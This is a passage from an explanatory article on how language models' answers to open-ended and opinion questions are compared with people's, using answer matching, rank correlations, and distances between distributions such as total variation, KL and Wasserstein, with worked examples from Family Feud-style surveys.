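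Boratko and colleagues tried three ways to match answers to categories. The first, exact matching, accepts only wordings that a crowd worker had used. The second adds synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. The third uses RoBERTa to turn answers into vectors and assigns each answer to the most similar category, unless the match is very weak.

They also checked the three methods against matches made by hand. Precision here is the share of a method's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of correct matches that it finds. The table gives both, then the five-answer scores. The question-answering model extracts its answers from Reddit posts.

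| Matching method | Precision | Recall | Question-answering model | GPT-2 | GPT-2 trained on *Family Feud* | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 0.466 | 6.8 | 18.3 | 40.1 | 72.5 |
| WordNet | 0.996 | 0.581 | 9.1 | 23.0 | 46.6 | 76.0 |
| RoBERTa | 0.762 | 0.661 | 57.1 | 52.0 | 63.0 | 80.1 |

GPT-2 scores well above the question-answering model with exact matching (18.3 to 6.8) but below it with RoBERTa matching (52.0 to 57.1), even though the models and their answers are the same in both comparisons.

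GPT-2 was probably the better model. WordNet matching ranks GPT-2 higher and makes almost no false matches, whereas about a quarter of RoBERTa's matches are wrong. The question-answering model also gave some very poor answers, such as "arch", "everything", "togashi" and "power" when asked for something a monk probably wouldn't own. A lenient matching method can assign answers like these to a category, which would explain why the model's score rose more than eightfold.

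Exact matching, by contrast, misses more than half of the correct matches, so models score higher if they happen to use the crowd workers' wording. The gap between people and the best model is 32 points with exact matching but only 17 with RoBERTa. Boratko and colleagues recommend WordNet as a compromise, though it also misses about four in ten correct matches.

The human scores also include sampling noise. They come from only 30 additional people per question, while GPT-2's lists come from 300 samples. In the morning example, nobody in a sample of 30 people would mention coffee about 16% of the time. A larger human sample would probably have scored higher.

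In 2026, Jo tested Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on the same questions, using software to group the 100 answers it generated for each one. On about 30% of the questions, none of the model's answers matched any that people had given. Training the model on other *Family Feud* questions cut this to 20%. Failures like these can come from the matching as well as from the model.

### Can language models do the matching?

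Newer language models are much better at recognizing different wordings of the same answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a model a free-form answer and the correct one, and asked whether they matched. On mathematics questions, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with an automatic checker (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). On science and general-knowledge questions, the best models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

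DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 on the mathematics questions when it was given the correct answer as a reference, but 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without one. This is encouraging for studies that use P@5, because people's categories can serve as the reference in a survey.

But Chandak and colleagues tested only questions with a single correct answer, and they warn that their results don't apply to questions with several. Survey categories can also overlap. "Get ready" could mean showering, getting dressed or both, so a matcher has to choose one category, count several or reject the answer. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether models could raise their scores by giving vague answers, which could work when broad answers fit many categories.

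Language models do less well at judging whether longer answers express the same idea. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) showed teachers three comments on the same essay or mathematics lesson and asked which differed most in content. They tested 36 automated methods on the same task. Language models came closest to the teachers, doing 11% to 18% better than the other methods, but still fell short of expert agreement. The models did better at picking the odd one out than at rating how similar two comments were. For methods that sort texts into topics, the number of topics affected the results, much as the number of categories does in a survey.

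The comments averaged about 140 words, so short survey answers should be easier. Nam and colleagues recommend using language models to reduce the experts' workload without replacing their review. For a survey, two people could check the uncertain matches and group the answers separately, and the researcher could then score each model under both groupings. If a different model scores highest under each grouping, the survey doesn't show which model's answers are closer to people's.

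## What do both kinds of score miss about how common each answer is?

P@5, tau and rho depend only on the order of the answers, so they don't measure how much more common one answer is than another. A model that ranks the eight morning activities as people do gets a perfect score on all three, even if 90% of its answers are "shower".

| | shower | breakfast | get dressed | find keys | make coffee | feed the pet | say goodbye | pray |
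|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (%) | 40 | 25 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Model (%) | 90 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

This model scores 1 on all three, but its total variation distance from people, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, is 0.50. The distance is also the proportion of the model's replies that would have to change for the shares to match, so here 50 in every 100 would have to switch from "shower" to other answers.

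Rank correlation can also be very low when a model's percentages are close to people's, if the answers are about equally common. Suppose people give five answers 22, 21, 20, 19 and 18% of the time, and a model gives the same answers 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22% of the time. Tau and rho are both −1, the worst possible score, but the total variation distance is only 0.06. A survey of 100 people would typically differ from its own population by more than that (about 0.08), so the reversed order hardly matters.

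The order of the answers does limit the distance when some answers are much more common than others. On the morning question, 65 people in 100 named the shower or breakfast. A model with exactly the reverse of people's order would give those two answers least often, in less than a quarter of its replies, so it must be more than 0.40 away from people. But a model with the same order as people can be almost 0.60 away if it says "shower" nearly every time.

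### Three ways to measure the distance

Misplacing 2% of replies adds 0.02 to the total variation distance, whichever categories they move between. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead compares the shares as ratios. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the answers, where p is an answer's share of people's replies and q is its share of the model's. The divergence is 0 when the shares match and infinite if the model never gives an answer that even one person gave.

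The table applies both measures to the morning question, using natural logarithms for KL and tau-a for tau.

| Model's shares | Tau | Total variation | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| shower 25% and breakfast 40%, the rest as people | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| shower 55%, every other share cut by a quarter | 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 12.5% for every activity | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| shower 90%, as in the first example | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
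| "shower" every time | 0.25 | 0.60 | infinite |

Unlike tau, total variation distance increases more when the swapped answers have shares that are further apart. Swapping the shares of the shower and breakfast adds 0.15 to the distance, while swapping those of the goodbyes and praying adds 0.02.

Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the share moved multiplied by the distance it moves. So it needs answers with distances between them, such as the points on a rating scale. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses it for OpinionQA, a dataset of about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. The paper gives the example of a question that everyone answers with "A great deal". A model that always says "A fair amount" is closer to people than one that always says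 "Not at all", but total variation distance is 1 for both. If these three answers are the first, second and last options on a four-point scale, the Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3.

Free answers seldom have a scale like this, though numbers and times of day do. Nobody can say, for example, whether breakfast is nearer to a shower or to finding keys. A researcher could use software to measure how similar the answers are in meaning, but the result would depend on the software. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, chose the measure to suit the question, using total variation for votes and Wasserstein distance for answers on a five-point scale.

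### Changing the shares without changing the order

Temperature changes the shares of single-token answers but not their order, though it can reorder categories that contain several wordings, as an earlier example showed. At temperature T, the model raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the model that says "shower" 90% of the time, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would reduce that share from 90% to 55% and the total variation distance from 0.50 to 0.19. P@5, tau and rho would all stay at 1.

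Jo measured the effect of temperature on OpinionQA with Llama-3.2-1B. The average Wasserstein distance between the model and people was 0.22. Using the single temperature that worked best overall reduced it to 0.17, and choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11. A rank correlation would have shown no improvement, because changing the temperature left every ranking the same.

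Choosing a temperature for each question isn't practical, because it requires knowing people's answers in advance. Jo also trained the model on people's answers to some of the questions, which reduced the distance to 0.13 on questions left out of the training. Unlike temperature, training can correct a wrong order of answers, but Jo didn't measure how much of the improvement came from correcting the order.

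Training helped less with the open-ended questions from *Family Feud*, where the average total variation distance on new questions fell from about 0.74 to 0.67. Around half of that improvement probably came from a drop in questions with no matching answers, each of which counts as a distance of 1, so the shares on the other questions improved only slightly. The training also made the model cut off about a third of its short stories and tell jokes without punchlines.

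Jo's other measurement on these questions gives a lower distance, 0.45, but it isn't comparable because it adds up the differences only over answers that people gave and ignores the rest of the model's probability. A model that gave none of people's answers would score 0.5 instead of 1, which would look better than the trained model's 0.67. Jo recognises that total variation isn't appropriate here. Counting everything else the model might say as one extra category would fix this.

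Santurkar and colleagues applied temperature to people's answers instead. They sharpened each political group's distribution until it mostly contained the group's most popular opinion, then compared models with both the original and sharpened distributions. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, came close to the most popular views of liberals and moderates. Judged only by its top answers, it would seem highly representative of Democrats, but it left out the views of Democrats who disagreed with the majority.

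### A score based on answer shares

Cheng and colleagues built a score for open-ended questions that directly compares each answer's share among people with its share among the model's answers. Their dataset, Commonsense Frame Completion, has 101 questions, each asking for a detail that a short sentence leaves out, with 100 answers per question from crowd workers in the United States. In a sentence about putting cheese on a pizza, the missing detail is the tool, and people's answers included "hands" and "spoon".

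Software sorts people's answers into categories and matches the model's answers to them. The score is the KL divergence between each category's share of people's answers and its share of the model's, so lower is better. Another 30 people scored 0.06 on the test questions, while the best models, which included GPT-3.5, scored 0.61. GPT-4 scored 0.66 without an example and 0.68 with one. Those models are old, so the gap may be much smaller for current ones.

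To test the score, Cheng and colleagues made 50 artificial sets of answers for each question by mixing a model's answers with people's and with random noise. They compared the new score's ranking of these sets with an expert standard. The average rank correlation was between 0.67 and 0.79, depending on the dataset and how they formed the categories. For the ProtoQA scorer, which gives points for popular answers near the top of a list, it was between 0.17 and 0.26.

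This comparison favours the new score because the expert standard is also a KL divergence. The experts grouped answers and checked which of the model's answers belonged in which group, and Cheng and colleagues used those groups to calculate the divergence. Nobody judged which set of answers was more like people's. The high correlation shows that software can replace much of the experts' sorting, but it doesn't show that KL divergence measures resemblance better than ProtoQA's points do.

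A second test is more informative because it separates three kinds of error. The table shows each score's correlation with the expert standard when the categories are made by hand.

| Error in the model's answers | ProtoQA's scorer | New score |
|---|---|---|
| some answers missing | 0.733 | 0.875 |
| answers in the wrong order | 0.320 | 0.791 |
| right order but wrong shares | −0.025 | 0.245 |

ProtoQA's scorer doesn't detect wrong shares when the order is right, and P@5, tau and rho couldn't either. The new score also detects them poorly, even though the standard is the same kind of divergence calculated from the same categories. Only the automatic matching could cause the difference, so its mistakes must be large enough to hide many of the errors in the shares. Comparing shares therefore requires more accurate matching than identifying the common answers does.

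### Are models' answers less varied than people's?

Models usually give a narrower range of answers than people do. The clearest evidence comes from Parikh, who counted one-word answers and so didn't need software to judge their similarity. Asked to name a tree, 105 models said "oak" in 95% of their replies, while 31% of the American students did. That difference alone means the total variation distance is at least 0.64. The most common answer had a larger share among models than among students in 18 of 20 categories. Rarer answers almost disappeared. Asked for a fruit, 14% of the students said "orange", but only 3 of the models' 828 replies were "orange".

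A single model can be even more repetitive. Jang and colleagues had a model answer 20 opinion questions as five different people, 50 times each. For 57 of the 100 pairs of person and question, it gave the same answer all 50 times.

The evidence from longer answers is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked models 100 open-ended questions 50 times each and measured how similar the replies were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity between a model's replies to the same question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar replies, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

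Jiang and colleagues didn't collect answers from people for comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that two replies can score above 0.8 just because they answer the same question. Among pairs of replies with different ideas, 20% to 32% did so. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a question explains only part of the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted 750 metaphors about time by what they compared it to, and 80.5% mentioned a river, although people might also favour rivers.

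*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing human comparison. The researchers gave 23 openly available models 390 prompts in 13 languages, each of which about three people had already answered. The average similarity was 0.857 for two replies from the same model, 0.750 for replies from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two people. The models' replies were about four times as long as people's, but cutting every reply to 500 characters barely changed the gap on a measure based on shared sequences of letters. The main exception was Basque, where different models' replies were less alike than different people's.

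Models' answers can also be more varied than people's. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people used words more evenly than any model on two sentence-completion tasks, but Gemini 2.5 at a high temperature used them more evenly than people on a word-association task. According to the study, a model's words can be spread more evenly than people's but still include fewer rare ones.

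### Which scores would reveal a narrow range?

P@5, tau and rho can't show that a model's range of answers is narrow if the ranking comes from the model's probabilities or from a list it wrote. If the ranking comes from repeated sampling, ties may reveal an extreme case. A model that only says "shower" has a tau-a of 0.25, for example. But it could score 1 by occasionally giving the rarer answers, as long as their frequencies were in the right order.

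Total variation and KL detect the mismatch but don't show whether the model's answers are more concentrated or more spread out than people's. A distance of 0.40 on the morning question could come from a model that says "shower" 80% of the time or from one that gives all eight activities equally often. The top answer's share distinguishes the two, since it is 80% for the first model and 12.5% for the second, compared with 40% for people.

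The effective number of answers uses the whole distribution. It is e raised to the distribution's entropy, and it equals the number of answers if all are equally common. For the morning question it is 5.1 for people and 1.6 for the model that says "shower" 90% of the time. With one vote per model, Parikh found an average of 2.2 effective answers among models and 8.9 among students. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) uses the same measure for ratings on a six-point scale, and people's ratings were also more varied than models'.

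But the effective number doesn't show which answers are common. If a model swapped the shares of "shower" and "pray", it would still have 5.1 effective answers, even though its total variation distance from people would be 0.39. So the effective number is useful only alongside a score that compares the answers themselves.

A model can exactly match the share of people who give each answer even if its simulated people differ too little from one another. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used an experiment in which each person twice chose the colour they most associated with a word such as "chalk". One person's two choices were generally more alike than two different people's, so the variety came partly from real differences between people. The overall shares could be the same if everyone had the same associations and chose among them at random. Murthy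 and colleagues simulated groups of people with ten small models by raising the temperature or describing a different person in each prompt. In none of the models did the simulated individuals differ as much as real people. Models trained on human or AI preferences generally did worse than similar models without that training.

### What distribution scores lose

Distribution scores need more data as the number of categories grows, because sampling noise makes even a perfect model look different from people. On the morning question, a model with the population's true shares would have an average total variation distance of about 0.09 from a survey of 100 people. With fifty equally common answers, the average distance would be 0.27, and reducing it to 0.09 would take roughly nine times as many respondents. Cheng and colleagues calculated that 100 answers per question were enough for their purposes,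 but only for questions with up to eight categories.

KL divergence also depends on smoothing, which means adding a small amount to every category so that no share is zero. Cheng and colleagues add one imaginary answer to each category, for both people and models. On the morning question, a model that said "shower" in all 100 replies would then have a divergence of 1.23 from people. If it said "shower" in all 1,000 replies, the divergence would be 2.59, because one imaginary answer counts for less among 1,000 real ones. The model's behaviour would be the same in both cases, and so would its total variation distance without smoothing (0.60). The number of replies matters in practice because Cheng and colleagues used 200 from one version of GPT-2 and 100 from another.

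A model can also get a good distribution score with the answers in the wrong order. The model that ranks breakfast above the shower and the one that gives "shower" 55% of the time are both 0.15 away from people, but only the second matches people's most common answer. A model that gives all eight activities equally often doesn't distinguish common answers from rare ones, yet it is closer to people (0.40) than the model that ranks them perfectly but gives "shower" 90% of the time (0.50).

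Something like this may have happened in Santurkar and colleagues' study. Of the nine models they tested, ada, a small early one, had the answers closest to those of every political and income group they compared. It could have done so by spreading its probability widely over the options, which takes little information about anyone's opinions. A rank correlation would help check this, because evenly spread guesses would score about 0 on average.

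The best way to get answers from a model can also depend on the score. Ahnert and colleagues tried eight methods on four political surveys. When they checked the most probable answer for each simulated person, having the model choose one option worked best on three of the surveys. When they compared the share of each answer in whole groups, having the model state a probability for every option worked best. A researcher who chose a method using only top answers could therefore get worse estimates of how common each answer is.
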